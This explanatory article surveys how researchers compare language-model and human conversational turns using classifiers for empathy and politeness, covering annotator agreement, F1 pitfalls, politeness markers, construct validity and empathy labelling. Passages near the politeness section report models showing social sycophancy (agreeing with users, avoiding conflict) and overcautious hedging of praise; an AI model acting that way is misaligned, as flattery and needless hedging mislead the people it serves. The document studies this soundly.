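# Measuring how human-like a language model's conversation is with classifiers for empathy, politeness and self-concept

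## What it means to compare a chatbot's turns with a person's

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. To measure how closely a model's conversation resembles a person's, some researchers train a second program, called a classifier, to detect a quality studied in psychology, such as empathy or politeness. They run the classifier on what a person wrote and on what the model wrote at the same point in the same conversation. The closer the two results, the more human-like they take the model to be.

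In an invented exchange, Ruth texts her friend Colin that she didn't get the job and that the company went with someone internal. Colin writes back, "ugh, sorry. drinks later?" A researcher gives Ruth's message to a language model and asks it to reply in Colin's place. The model writes, "I'm so sorry to hear that. It's completely understandable to feel disappointed after all the work you put in. Internal hires are often settled before the interviews even start, so please don't take this as a judgment on you. Would you like to talk through your next steps?" Each message is a *turn*, which some researchers call an utterance. Colin's reply is the *reference turn*, the message a person wrote at the point where the model had to write.

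The model's turn is twelve times as long as Colin's and, on the surface, warmer. Real models tend this way too. Furniturewala, Jaidka and Sharma (2024), in *Impact of Decoding Methods on Human Alignment of Conversational LLMs*, complain that training models to be perfect assistants has given them an eager, over-enthusiastic voice, closer to instructional text than to talk. Readers don't seem to mind the warmth. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026), people rated answers to 101 Reddit posts from people seeking support. Answers by humans with a background in psychology averaged 3.71 for empathy, and answers by three language models averaged between 4.14 and 4.20. A model can therefore fail to match human empathy scores because its own are too high.

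### From a trait to a score

The first of the method's five steps is to choose a trait. In psychology, a trait is a disposition that holds across situations, lasts over time and differs between people. A state is a passing thought, feeling or condition. *Psychological Metrics for Dialog System Evaluation* (Giorgi, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023) classifies emotions as states and personality as a trait. Colin's annoyance on Ruth's behalf is a state, while a sympathetic nature would be a trait. A program that takes a text and returns the probability, presence or degree of a psychological quality is called a *trait classifier*, but the term is loose because the quality may be a state. Colin's four words may show sympathy at that moment, but they are weak evidence about his character.

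A researcher who picks empathy can't observe it directly, so they have to turn it into something people can mark in a text, such as "the writer expresses concern for someone else's misfortune, yes or no". Psychologists call the abstract quality a construct and the markable version its operationalisation. The operationalisation usually misses part of the construct. Colin's offer of drinks might be the most caring thing in either message, but a labeller looking for explicit words of concern would pass over it.

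Labelling comes next. People read a large number of texts, usually ones that have nothing to do with the conversations under study, and mark each for the chosen quality. They won't always agree. One labeller reads "drinks later?" as an offer of company and another reads it as a change of subject. *Annotator agreement* is the degree to which people who label the same text independently give it the same label. Raw percentages flatter the labellers, because two people who both answer "no" most of the time will often coincide by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

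$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of texts on which the two labellers agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 80 texts out of 100, and each labels 70 of them "no", chance would produce agreement on 58 (0.7 × 0.7 plus 0.3 × 0.3), and kappa is 0.22 divided by 0.42, or about 0.52. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Krippendorff's alpha is a related statistic that can be used with more than two labellers. Giorgi and colleagues had crowd workers rate chatbot conversations for qualities such as relevance and coherence, and obtained an average alpha of 0.63 for single turns and 0.45 for whole conversations.

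With the labels in hand, the researcher trains the classifier. The usual starting point is a language model that has already learned from a great deal of general text, which the researcher then adjusts on the labelled examples until its outputs reproduce the labels. Some labelled texts stay out of the training, to serve as a test. Say that 100 such texts include 40 that people marked as empathic, and that the classifier flags 50, of which 30 are among the 40. Its *precision* is 30 out of 50, or 0.60, and its *recall* is 30 out of 40, or 0.75. The *F1 score* is the harmonic mean of the two:

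$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.60 \times 0.75}{0.60 + 0.75} \approx 0.67$$

An F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and falls sharply if either precision or recall is poor. *Macro F1* computes the score for each class separately and averages the results, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. Furniturewala and colleagues' classifiers reached an F1 of 0.71 for empathy and a macro F1 of 0.83 for self-concept (signs of autonomy, competence and relatedness in a message). Both figures measure how closely the classifiers match the labels. If the labellers systematically missed offers of drinks, a classifier with a perfect F1 would miss them too.

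The fourth step is to run the finished classifier on both replies. Suppose it assigns an empathy probability of 0.40 to Colin's reply and 0.75 to the model's.

The remaining step is to score the difference. The simplest way is subtraction, which gives a gap of 0.35. Furniturewala and colleagues instead use cross-entropy, which measures how badly one set of probabilities predicts another, so a lower score means a closer match. They then average the scores over all the turns of a conversation. Both methods give a distance. By subtraction, a curt reply with an empathy probability of 0.05 would be as far from Colin's turn as the model's warm reply is, so the gap alone doesn't show whether the model was too kind or too cold.

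### Three meanings of "human-like"

A small distance means that the model's turn matches the reference turn in one respect. Researchers also call a model human-like when people cannot tell it from a human, or when its text sounds human to readers. A model can have one of these properties without the others, even though researchers use the same word for all three.

In the Turing test, a judge chats by text and then decides who is the person. The judge has no reference turn to compare with the model's, so the model may write anything that some person might plausibly have written. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* describes experiments in which judges talked to a human and a model at once. They picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when its instructions gave it a persona to play, and 36% of the time without one. Whether a model passes therefore depends on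 its instructions and on the judges. The most recent result comes from Finland, where the researchers had expected the language and culture to make imitation harder. In the 36 games of *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), the judges' final verdict was right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided 3 times.

Ruth would probably not mistake the 48 words she got for a person's. Hasan, Zhao and Hoque (2026), in *HAL*, looked for the cues that separate humans from models in Turing test transcripts, and the cue with the largest weight was keeping replies brief and casual without over-explaining. If the model had written "well you did say the interview went badly", it could easily have passed for a friend. But that reply is much less sympathetic than Colin's, so it might pass as human and still fail to match the reference turn on empathy.

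Whether text sounds human is a matter of impression, regardless of who wrote it. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HumT DumT*, observe that although people produce all language, many readers find "I love you!" more human-like than "2 + 2 = 4". Their measure of human-like tone tends to give higher scores to text with warmth and first-person pronouns. The model's message to Ruth, which opens with "I'm so sorry", could well score high on such a measure. It would then sound human even though it fails to match Colin and shows that a machine wrote it.

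Readers' impressions can also be wrong. *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (2022) reports an experiment with machine-written self-descriptions, chosen because a classifier predicted that readers would think a person wrote them. Readers attributed 65.7% of these to a person, a higher share than for self-descriptions that people had written. In the earlier experiments that supplied the classifier's training data, participants were 5% more likely to suspect a machine when a text had grammatical problems, although such texts were 15% less likely to be machine-written. Readers might likewise have taken Colin's missing capitals as a sign that he was a machine.

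### Why researchers looked beyond shared words

Matching a reply to a reference turn is a much older idea than running trait classifiers on both. *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation* (Finch and Choi, 2020) surveyed 20 papers on open-ended chatbots and found that the most common automatic measures scored how well the system's reply matched the human one. Fourteen of the papers used BLEU, a measure from machine translation. BLEU counts how many of the words, word pairs and longer runs in a candidate text also occur in the reference, and penalises candidates that are too short. ROUGE, from automatic summarisation, instead counts how much of the reference occurs in the candidate. Colin's turn and the model's share one word, "sorry", and no word pairs, so BLEU would score the model's turn at or near zero.

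Scoring by word overlap is tolerable in translation, where good versions of a sentence tend to share vocabulary, but good replies in a conversation may share few words or none. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which someone suggests going to see a film. The human reply refuses and proposes something active, while the candidate reply agrees and mentions a new film about Turing. Both replies are sensible, but they have no words in common, so BLEU gives the candidate 0. *A Comprehensive Assessment of Dialog Evaluation Metrics* (Yeh, Eskenazi and Mehri, 2021) calls this the one-to-many nature of dialogue. Many replies suit any given message, so it makes little sense to penalise a system for choosing a different one from the person.

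Liu and colleagues also checked the measures against people's ratings of how appropriate each reply was. On Twitter conversations, the best overlap measure, a version of BLEU that counts matching words and word pairs, had a rank correlation of 0.36 with the ratings. On technical-support chats about the Ubuntu operating system, no measure correlated significantly. Two randomly chosen halves of the human raters correlated with each other at about 0.95. Differences in length explained some of the measures' poor agreement with the ratings. When candidate and reference differed in length by six words or more, the average single-word BLEU score dropped from 0.17 to 0.10, while the human ratings barely changed. This sensitivity to length is a serious problem when comparing Colin's four words with the model's 48.

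Embeddings make it possible to compare meanings rather than exact words. An embedding represents a word as a list of numbers, and words that occur in similar contexts have similar lists, so "upset" can count as a near match for "sad". Liu and colleagues tested several embedding-based measures and found rank correlations of 0.21 to 0.23 on Twitter and no significant correlation on Ubuntu. They interpreted this to mean that such measures mostly detect whether a reply is on topic. BERTScore, a newer measure, uses embeddings that take the surrounding words into account, but a reply can be on topic and still have the wrong tone. For example, "They had an internal candidate, you never stood a chance" stays close to Ruth's subject but is very unkind.

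These measures also don't capture how a conversation develops. *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue* (2026) compares models with people who offer emotional support over several turns. The models repeated the same kind of move, such as giving advice, from one turn to the next about twice as often as people did. Word-pair overlap, BLEU and BERTScore between consecutive turns did not detect this difference.

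Some researchers responded by dropping the reference turn and scoring each reply against the conversation so far, which Yeh and colleagues call reference-free evaluation. Giorgi and colleagues argued that overlap measures miss the psychological side of a conversation, and proposed adding measures of emotion, empathy and personality. The trait-classifier comparison keeps the reference turn but loosens what counts as a match. The reply "oh no, that's rotten, want to call?" shares no words with Colin's but could still get the same empathy score. This solves only part of the one-to-many problem, because Colin might just as naturally have sent three kind paragraphs or a single sad face.

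### Whether the score measures what its name says

The comparison depends on whether the classifier's empathy score actually measures empathy. This is a question of *construct validity*, which *Measuring what Matters* (2025) defines as whether a test measures the phenomenon it is meant to measure. The idea comes from psychological testing, where researchers needed a way to vet tests for things, such as personality, that nobody can verify directly. Philosophers of psychology still disagree about what establishes construct validity. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) describes one account in which it depends on whether scores correlate with other constructs as theory predicts, and another in which it depends on the evidence and assumptions that link a score to its interpretation and use.

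An empathy score should rise and fall with other measures of empathy (*convergent validity*) and not just track something else (*discriminant validity*). The model's 0.75 might reflect concern for Ruth, or it might reflect length or stock phrases like "completely understandable". A researcher could test for the effect of length by padding Colin's message with neutral words and checking whether its score rises. The labels should also cover all the important aspects of empathy, including offers of drinks (*content validity*). *Evaluating Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (Braggaar, Liebrecht and colleagues, 2023) warns that different measures of one construct capture different aspects of it, and that some aspects may not be captured by any of them.

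With a valid classifier, a researcher could establish that the model's turn was more empathic than Colin's. To conclude that the model is less human-like, the researcher would also have to show that human and machine conversation differ in empathy, and that what Colin typed that afternoon is a fair sample of how people answer a friend.

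## How politeness is rated by crowds and detected in text

Much of the research on detecting politeness in English builds on the labels in the Stanford Politeness Corpus. In *A computational approach to politeness with application to social factors*, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Sudhof and colleagues (2013) built the corpus from online requests, paid crowd workers to rate them, and trained a classifier on the ratings. Furniturewala and colleagues later compared models and people on several qualities, including politeness.

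The theory behind the corpus comes from the linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson. In their account, everyone has a public self-image, called face. Positive face is the wish for other people's approval, and negative face is the wish to act without interference. A request threatens the hearer's negative face because it pressures them to do something. Suppose Ruth wants Colin to read her CV. She can build rapport ("you're so good at this, have a look at my CV?"), which is positive politeness, or play down the imposition ("sorry to ask, would you possibly have time for my CV?"), which is negative politeness. She can also drop a hint ("nobody's read my CV yet"), which Brown and Levinson call going off-record. Or she can write "read my CV", which is bald on-record.

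### From a slider to a politeness score

Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues chose requests because people who impose on others have a reason to be polite. They took the requests from messages between Wikipedia editors and from comments on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Each request had exactly two sentences, which gave raters a little context and kept differences in length small. The second sentence always ended in a question mark.

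Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, all living in the United States, rated 4,353 requests from Wikipedia and 6,604 from Stack Exchange. They read the requests in batches of 13, imagined that each had come from a co-worker by email, and moved a slider between "very impolite" and "very polite". Five workers rated each request.

People use sliders differently, so the researchers converted each rating to a z-score:

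$$z = \frac{x - \mu_w}{\sigma_w}$$

Here $x$ is the worker's rating, $\mu_w$ is the average of all that worker's ratings, and $\sigma_w$ is their standard deviation. A rating of 80 from a worker who averages 70 with a standard deviation of 10 becomes +1, as does a rating of 70 from a worker who averages 50 with a standard deviation of 20. The politeness score of a request is the mean of its five z-scores.

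This removes differences in how workers use the scale, but it also makes zero roughly the average for the requests those workers saw. If Wikipedia editors are mostly courteous, a civil message could score below zero. Havaldar, Pressimone and colleagues (2023) skipped this step for their dataset in *Comparing Styles across Languages* because they didn't want to assume anything about how polite an average message is.

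To check agreement, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues sorted the requests by score into four equal groups and counted how often all five workers had moved the slider to the same side.

| Group of requests | Wikipedia, all five agree | Stack Exchange, all five agree |
|---|---|---|
| Least polite quarter | 62% | 37% |
| Second quarter | 8% | 4% |
| Third quarter | 3% | 6% |
| Most polite quarter | 51% | 46% |

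With randomly shuffled ratings, full agreement stayed below 20% in every quarter. The sorting explains part of the drop in the middle, because a request that splits the workers three to two usually averages near zero. Still, a "polite" or "impolite" label means very little for a request that split the workers.

The researchers therefore trained and tested their classifier only on the top and bottom quarters, which left 1,089 requests per class from Wikipedia and 1,651 per class from Stack Exchange. This was a sensible way to get trustworthy labels, but leaving out the middle half of the data made the task easier. The classifier's accuracy shows only how well it separates clearly polite requests from clearly impolite ones.

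### Markers and accuracy

The researchers wrote rules to find 20 politeness markers, using word lists and a program that works out the grammar of a sentence. For each marker, they calculated the average politeness score of the Wikipedia requests that contained it, and the share of those requests that were in the most polite quarter of all requests. A random sample of requests would average 0 and have 25% in that quarter.

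| Marker | Average score | In the most polite quarter | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gratitude | 0.87 | 78% | "I really appreciate" |
| Deference | 0.78 | 70% | "Nice work so far" |
| "Please" inside a sentence | 0.49 | 57% | "Could you please" |
| "Could" or "would" | 0.47 | 52% | "Would you" |
| Apology | 0.36 | 53% | "Sorry to bother you" |
| Hedge | 0.14 | 28% | "I suggest" |
| "Please" at the start | -0.30 | 22% | "Please do not remove" |
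| Appeal to fact | -0.38 | 13% | "In fact you did" |
| Direct start | -0.43 | 9% | "So can you" |

The two results for "please" show why counting words isn't enough. Inside a sentence, the word usually accompanies other softening, as in "could you please". At the start, it tends to introduce a command, and the researchers suggest that it can then seem insincere. The scores are averages over whole requests, so adding them up would wrongly assume that each marker contributes a fixed amount. In "could you please", for example, some of the politeness attributed to "please" may come from "could".

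They then trained two support vector machines, classifiers that look for the boundary that best separates two classes. One used only the words in each request, and the other also used the markers. For a human benchmark, the researchers had three new workers rate each request and checked whether their average rating fell on the correct side of zero.

On Wikipedia, the classifier with markers was right 83.8% of the time, compared with 79.8% for the one using words alone, and came close to the 86.7% that people achieved. The same classifier, trained on Wikipedia but tested on Stack Exchange, was right only 67.5% of the time, while people were right 80.9% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the classifier beat chance by only a little over half as much as people did. Training on Stack Exchange and testing on Wikipedia worked better, at 75.4%.

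Moving from Wikipedia to Stack Exchange is also a small change of domain, because both sets consist of two-sentence English requests between people on public websites and were rated by the same procedure. Text messages between friends differ much more. *Leveraging Machine-Generated Rationales to Facilitate Social Meaning Detection in Conversations* (2024) attributes the continuing difficulty of transfer to trained models' reliance on cues that tend to be either specific to one domain or limited to strongly overt politeness. The documentation of the released code, *Stanford Politeness API* (2017), describes it as a classifier "for requests", so it may not be reliable on other kinds of text.

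The classifier gives each new request a score between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that the request belongs to the polite class. A higher score doesn't necessarily mean a more polite request, though people often read it that way. A brief, unmistakable "thank you" could score higher than a long, considerate message without any of the usual markers.

### A list of markers makes no judgement

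ConvoKit, a free software package for analysing conversations, has a politeness tool that is easy to confuse with the classifier. *ConvoKit* (Chang, Chiam and colleagues, 2020) describes the tool as attaching to each turn a list of counts that record which of the 2013 markers are present. The list doesn't show whether the turn is polite overall. Conversational Featurizer's *Politeness Strategies* lists 21 markers, one more than in 2013 because it has two entries for hedges.

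Suppose Ruth sends Colin a covering letter and asks what he thinks. He could reply, "Thanks for sending this! Great opening, the ending needs work." Or he could reply, "Sorry, could you maybe rework the ending?" If five raters put both replies at the same point on the slider, a good classifier would give them about the same score, even though they share almost no politeness markers. In the first reply, "thanks" counts as gratitude and "great opening" as deference and positive language. The second has an apology, a "could you" and a hedge ("maybe").

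Researchers can therefore compare classifier scores to test whether a model is as polite as a person, and marker lists to test whether it is polite in the same way. It is reasonable to want both from a human-like model, but a model can achieve one without the other.

Marker lists also produce errors, because their rules match words and grammatical patterns regardless of what the speaker means. When Colin answered the news about Ruth's job with "ugh, sorry", he was sympathising, but his reply would match the rule for apologies, which looks for words like "sorry". The model's reply contained "please don't take this as a judgment on you" and "Would you like to talk", which match markers of polite requests even though the model was offering comfort and help. That reply was also longer, so it had many more chances to match a marker.

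### Turns that are not requests

Most turns in a conversation between friends make no request. Soubki, Choi and Rambow (2024), in *Examining Gender and Power on Wikipedia Through Face and Politeness*, point out that the 2013 corpus covers only one way a speaker can affect someone's face. Following Brown and Levinson, they distinguish eight, since a turn can threaten or support the positive or negative face of either the speaker or the hearer. Criticism threatens the hearer's positive face, an apology threatens the speaker's own, and agreement supports the hearer's.

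How a turn affects someone's face doesn't determine how polite it sounds. Soubki and colleagues compare two questions from Wikipedia that both oblige the other editor to answer. One is a friendly query about the name of a category. The other asks why someone has requested a second review three days after the first one failed, and it comes across as a challenge. The researchers trained a model to label how sentences affect face and ran it on about 1.3 million sentences. When administrators expressed agreement, their turns counted as polite 4 percentage points less often than those of other editors. The politeness scores came from ConvoKit, and the researchers applied them to turns of every kind, so the finding depends on how accurate those scores are for turns that aren't requests.

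Politeness also varies with the speaker's role. When Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues ran their classifier on Stack Exchange comments, the politeness scores of people who had posted the original question averaged 0.65, while those of other commenters averaged 0.52. People who need help have more reason to be polite. Comparing a model's turn with the reference turn holds this role constant.

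One remedy is to collect ratings for all kinds of turns. Havaldar and colleagues took 22,800 short passages from Wikipedia discussions in English, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese, including statements as well as questions. Three native speakers rated each passage on a five-point scale, and the researchers trained their models on the whole range. Agreement was poor, with an average Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of 0.186. When they converted the Stanford ratings to the same five-point scale, they got 0.153. Fleiss' kappa exaggerates the disagreement here because it treats a choice between "polite" and "slightly polite" as a full disagreement, but the low values still show that raters agree little on fine differences in politeness.

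Agreement can be much higher. In *ADAB*, Al-Khalifa, Ghezaiel and colleagues (2026) had two Arabic linguists label 10,000 Arabic posts, comments and reviews as polite, neutral or impolite. Over nine months, the linguists trained together, labelled about 100 texts a day independently and then met to discuss them. Their kappa was 0.703. The improvement must come partly from using three labels instead of five and partly from two colleagues learning to apply the same rules, so the wider public may not agree with their labels.

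About 71% of the Arabic texts were neutral. If a similar share of everyday chat is neutral, most of its turns fall in the middle range that the 2013 classifier was never trained on.

Al-Khalifa and colleagues also compared ways of detecting politeness. MARBERT, a small language model they trained further on the labels, reached a macro F1 of 0.86. The best of the large models they only prompted, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with three examples, reached 0.71. With no examples, the same model had an accuracy of 0.75, but its macro F1 was only 0.29, the same as a program would score on that test by calling every text neutral.

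### Raters who disagree for a reason

The 2013 score is the average of five workers' ratings, so differences between workers are treated as noise. Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, tested whether some of those differences are systematic. They asked a sample of 506 people, representative of the US population by sex, age and race, to rate the politeness of 3,718 work emails from 1 to 5. Agreement between raters, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.43. Black participants rated the same emails 0.19 points higher than Asian participants did, and people aged 50 to 54 rated them 0.31 points higher than the youngest group did. People with a college degree gave ratings 0.15 points lower than those who had only finished high school, and women gave ratings 0.04 points lower than men.

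These shifts are small on a five-point scale and account for only part of the disagreement. But they don't cancel out if the workers come mostly from one group, and a classifier trained on their ratings will reproduce that group's standards. Some researchers now keep the disagreement as data. In *Politeness_Disagreement*, Wan, Kim and Kang re-released the Wikipedia half of the Stanford corpus with labels for how much the raters disagreed.

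Differences between languages are larger. Havaldar and colleagues found that words such as "bro" and "mate" made an English message ruder and a Japanese one more polite, and that yes/no questions were rude in Chinese but not in English. In one example, an English message asked someone to stop editing an article as soon as possible. Their model classified it as polite and a direct Chinese translation as rude. A bilingual speaker agreed that the request sounded more aggressive in Chinese, where people don't usually give strangers such blunt instructions. A classifier trained on American ratings can't represent these differences. Al-Khalifa and colleagues note that in Arabic, a prayer can have the same form whether it is a blessing or a curse.

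### How polite models are when they reply

Much current research on politeness and language models concerns the user's politeness. *No Universal Courtesy* (Mehta, Saxena and Chhikara, 2026), for example, examines how polite and rude prompts affect the quality of the answers. Fewer researchers have compared how polite models' and people's replies are.

An early study, *A Linguistic Comparison between Human and ChatGPT-Generated Conversations* (Sandler, Choung and colleagues, 2024), took 19,533 dialogues in which crowd workers discussed emotional situations, and had two copies of ChatGPT-3.5 talk to each other about the same situations. It compared the two sets using LIWC, a program that counts words from fixed lists. Words such as "thank" and "please" made up 0.22% of the human dialogues and 0.49% of ChatGPT's. These percentages correct for length, since the human dialogues averaged 58 words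 and ChatGPT's averaged 300. The gap in raw counts is far wider, with about one politeness word in every eight human dialogues and one or two in each of ChatGPT's. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and LIWC would count the "please" in "please, not this again" as polite.

Zhao and Hawkins (2025), in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, compared the ways people and models are polite, rather than how polite they are. In their scenarios, someone has given a performance or presentation and asks how it went. The instructions specify the replying speaker's true opinion, from zero to three hearts, and whether that speaker wants to be informative, kind or both. The researchers collected replies from 156 people and from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, and told the models to be brief. Two other language models labelled the politeness strategies in each reply, and the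 researchers checked and corrected the labels.

People and models both used more compliments and other positive politeness as the performance got better. People also hedged less and spoke more directly when they had good news, but the models kept more of their hedging and indirectness. Zhao and Hawkins worry that listeners will take hedged praise as faint praise. They suspect that models are overcautious because they were trained to avoid harm, though their experiment didn't test this. A single politeness score could easily miss this difference in hedging, since "awesome job!" and a carefully qualified compliment are both polite.

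*ELEPHANT* (2025) uses the idea of face to test whether models are too considerate. It defines social sycophancy as excessive preservation of the user's face, for example by agreeing with them or avoiding conflict. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) reports that *ELEPHANT* compared models with people on open-ended questions and on posts from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly, and that the models scored substantially higher on all five behaviours measured. This approach suits replies better than the Stanford corpus does, because telling someone they were in the wrong threatens their face without making a request.

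However, models aren't polite in every setting. In *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) had copies of a DeepSeek model play Werewolf, a game in which players accuse each other of being secret killers. In 88% of the turns that threatened someone's face, the players spoke bluntly, with no softening. The study had no human games for comparison, and accusations are part of the game.

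The 88% also depends on an LLM judge, a language model that the researchers prompted to label the text. The judge matched human labels on 91% of the researchers' own test items, but on only 70% of replies from Zhao and Hawkins's experiment, where it found just 1 of 14 indirect hints. Li and colleagues blame the labels, because the people who assigned them knew what the speaker really thought. Someone who knows that the speaker hated the recital will read "It was interesting" as a hint, but the judge was given only the words. This explanation is plausible, and it applies to any classifier that labels a turn without information about what the speaker thinks.

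A politeness classifier can give high ratings to replies that break another culture's rules of courtesy. *We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) tested models on taarof, a Persian custom of ritual courtesy. For example, if a taxi driver tells a passenger that the ride is free, the passenger should insist on paying. "That's very kind, thank you so much!" sounds gracious in English, but it takes the driver's polite offer literally. Intel's Polite Guard classifier rated 84.5% of Llama 3's replies as polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7% met Persian expectations in situations that called for taarof. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites the study as a reminder to keep questioning the construct validity of politeness measures.

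Gohari Sadr and colleagues gave some of the same scenarios to people. When the situation called for taarof, native Persian speakers responded appropriately 81.8% of the time, and people with no Iranian background 42.3% of the time. Llama 3 therefore responded appropriately about as often as people with no Iranian background.

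## How empathy is labelled, and whose empathy the label records

Empathy is partly a feeling, so a label for it can record what the writer felt or what a reader noticed, and these may differ. Someone who rates politeness only has to judge how a message comes across. Psychologists also disagree about how to define empathy. *Empathy Detection from Text, Audiovisual, Audio or Physiological Signals* (Hasan, Hossain and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier review that found 43 definitions. A common distinction is between cognitive empathy, which means understanding what someone else thinks and feels, and emotional empathy, which means sharing the feeling.

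Suppose a researcher wants to label Colin's "ugh, sorry. drinks later?" for empathy. She could ask Colin how moved he felt when he read Ruth's message, which would give a self-report of a state. She could give him a questionnaire about how he usually reacts to other people's troubles, which would measure a trait, and attach his score to everything he writes. She could ask Ruth how much empathy she received from him. Or she could show the exchange to strangers and ask them to rate how much empathy the reply expresses.

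*Findings of WASSA 2024 Shared Task on Empathy and Personality Detection* (Giorgi, Sedoc and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the same four possibilities, which it calls state, trait, perceived and turn-level empathy. Of the 45 datasets that Hasan and colleagues list, 30 have labels from outside observers and 13 have labels from the people whose empathy is in question. Some researchers don't use ratings at all. One Reddit dataset labels everything from the forums "Happy" and "OffMyChest" as empathic and everything from "CasualConversation" as not empathic, so a classifier trained on it may only learn to tell the forums apart.

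Some of these labels don't make sense for text written by a language model. A researcher can prompt a model to fill in an empathy questionnaire, but nobody has established that a feeling lies behind the answers. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, leave out trait empathy for a similar reason and ask only how the words might make someone feel. A conversation partner or an observer can rate the empathy of either a person or a model. In the 2024 shared task, some participants rated an AI system's empathy after chatting with it, but the system did not rate theirs.

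A researcher can still apply a classifier trained on self-reports to a model's text. The output estimates how much concern a person who wrote those words would have reported. The estimate could be right or wrong about what Colin felt, but the model may have no feeling to compare it with. Furniturewala and colleagues' empathy classifier was trained this way, on labels from the writers themselves.

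### Feelings about the news

Those labels come from Buechel, Buffone and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Empathy and Distress in Reaction to News Stories*. They considered third-party ratings a weak form of ground truth and wanted ratings from the people who had the feelings. Two psychology students collected 418 online news articles that seemed likely to evoke empathy, and 403 people recruited through Mechanical Turk each read five, chosen at random. After each article, participants rated their feelings, then wrote 300 to 800 characters about the article, as they would in a private message to a friend or a post for a group of friends.

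The ratings used a scale developed by the psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues. Six items measure empathic concern, a warm feeling for someone who is suffering: warm, tender, sympathetic, softhearted, moved and compassionate. Eight others, such as upset and alarmed, measure personal distress, the discomfort people feel on their own account when they see suffering. Participants rated every item from 1 to 7. The empathy label for a message is the average of the six empathy ratings:

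$$E = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{i=1}^{6} x_i$$

Someone who answers 5, 4, 6, 4, 5 and 6 therefore gets a score of 5.0. The researchers removed 155 messages that didn't follow the instructions, such as ones that copied from the article, and kept 1,860. One participant, who was sorry to hear about a couple's divorce, had an empathy score of 4.8 and a distress score of 3.1. Another, who wrote a sarcastic message about a man who smashed Donald Trump's star on the Hollywood Walk of Fame, had scores of 1.0 and 1.3. Over all the messages, the two scores were only moderately correlated, at 0.451.

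Only the writer can report the writer's feelings, so Buechel and colleagues calculated split-half reliability instead of annotator agreement. They divided the items at random into two groups, averaged each participant's ratings within each group and correlated the two sets of averages. After 100 such splits, the mean correlation was 0.875 for empathy and 0.924 for distress. People who felt tender also tended to feel compassionate, so the scale is consistent, but this doesn't show that the feeling affected what they wrote.

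A better test of that is whether a program can predict the rating from the message. Buechel and colleagues tried three models. The best, a small neural network, made predictions that had a correlation of 0.404 with the empathy ratings, which means they accounted for about 16% of the variation in the ratings. Later models did better. In the 2024 shared task, which used newer data of the same kind, the organisers' own model reached 0.629, or about 40% of the variation. A good deal of what people say they feel shows up in their writing, at least when they have just been asked to describe their thoughts and feelings at some length.

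The messages also differ from ordinary sympathy because they express concern for a third person. Participants wrote to a friend about strangers in the news, and "I feel awful for that family" suits such a message. Colin's "drinks later?" would not, because he was writing to the person who had the bad news.

### From news reactions to text messages

Furniturewala and colleagues built their classifier by fine-tuning DeBERTa V3 Large, a language model with 304 million parameters, on the 1,860 messages in four passes. The classifier predicts whether empathic concern is present, yes or no. They don't explain how they converted average ratings between 1 and 7 into a yes or a no. They may have used a set of binary labels that Hasan and colleagues list for the same dataset.

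The cut-off matters a great deal for interpreting the classifier's F1 score of 0.71. If a share $p$ of the messages counts as empathic, a program that always answers "yes" has a precision of $p$ and a recall of 1, so its score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

*EmpathBERT* (Guda, Garimella and Chhaya, 2021) used a version of the data in which 916 of the 1,860 messages were labelled empathic. Always answering "yes" would give an F1 of 0.66 on this data, so F1 can be misleading. BERT, an older language model, had an F1 of 0.656 before any training on the task, although it was right only 49.0% of the time. The paper's best model was right 67.8% of the time, but its F1 was only 0.671.

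If Furniturewala and colleagues used the same labels, their classifier's F1 score of 0.71 was about 0.05 higher than that of a program that labels every message empathic. If they chose a lower cut-off that made 55% of the messages empathic, that program would also have scored 0.71. DeBERTa is a stronger model than BERT, so their classifier probably did learn something useful, but we can't tell how much from the F1 score alone.

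The score also applies only to reactions to news stories, but the researchers ran the classifier on conversations, including text messages from the BOLT corpus. The news reactions have a median length of 84 tokens (words and punctuation marks), and the shortest has 52. BOLT contains 3,674,802 words in 375,967 messages, or about 10 words per message, so even the shortest training example is about five times as long as the average BOLT message. The classifier learned the "no" label from whole paragraphs written without much warmth, and its training included no short messages like "ok see you at 6".

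This could easily distort a comparison between Colin and the model, because the model's 48-word reply is nearly as long as the shortest training examples, while Colin's is only four words.

### How well one version of empathy carries over to another

Lahnala, Welch and colleagues (2025), in *The Muddy Waters of Modeling Empathy in Language*, tested more generally whether learning to detect empathy in one dataset helps with another. Their 18 tasks, drawn from nine English datasets, included predicting Buechel and colleagues' ratings, rating condolences on Reddit and labelling replies in mental-health forums. Some tasks, such as identifying an emotion, were only related to empathy. For each of the 306 ordered pairs of tasks, they trained a model on the first task and then on the second, and compared it with a model trained only on the second.

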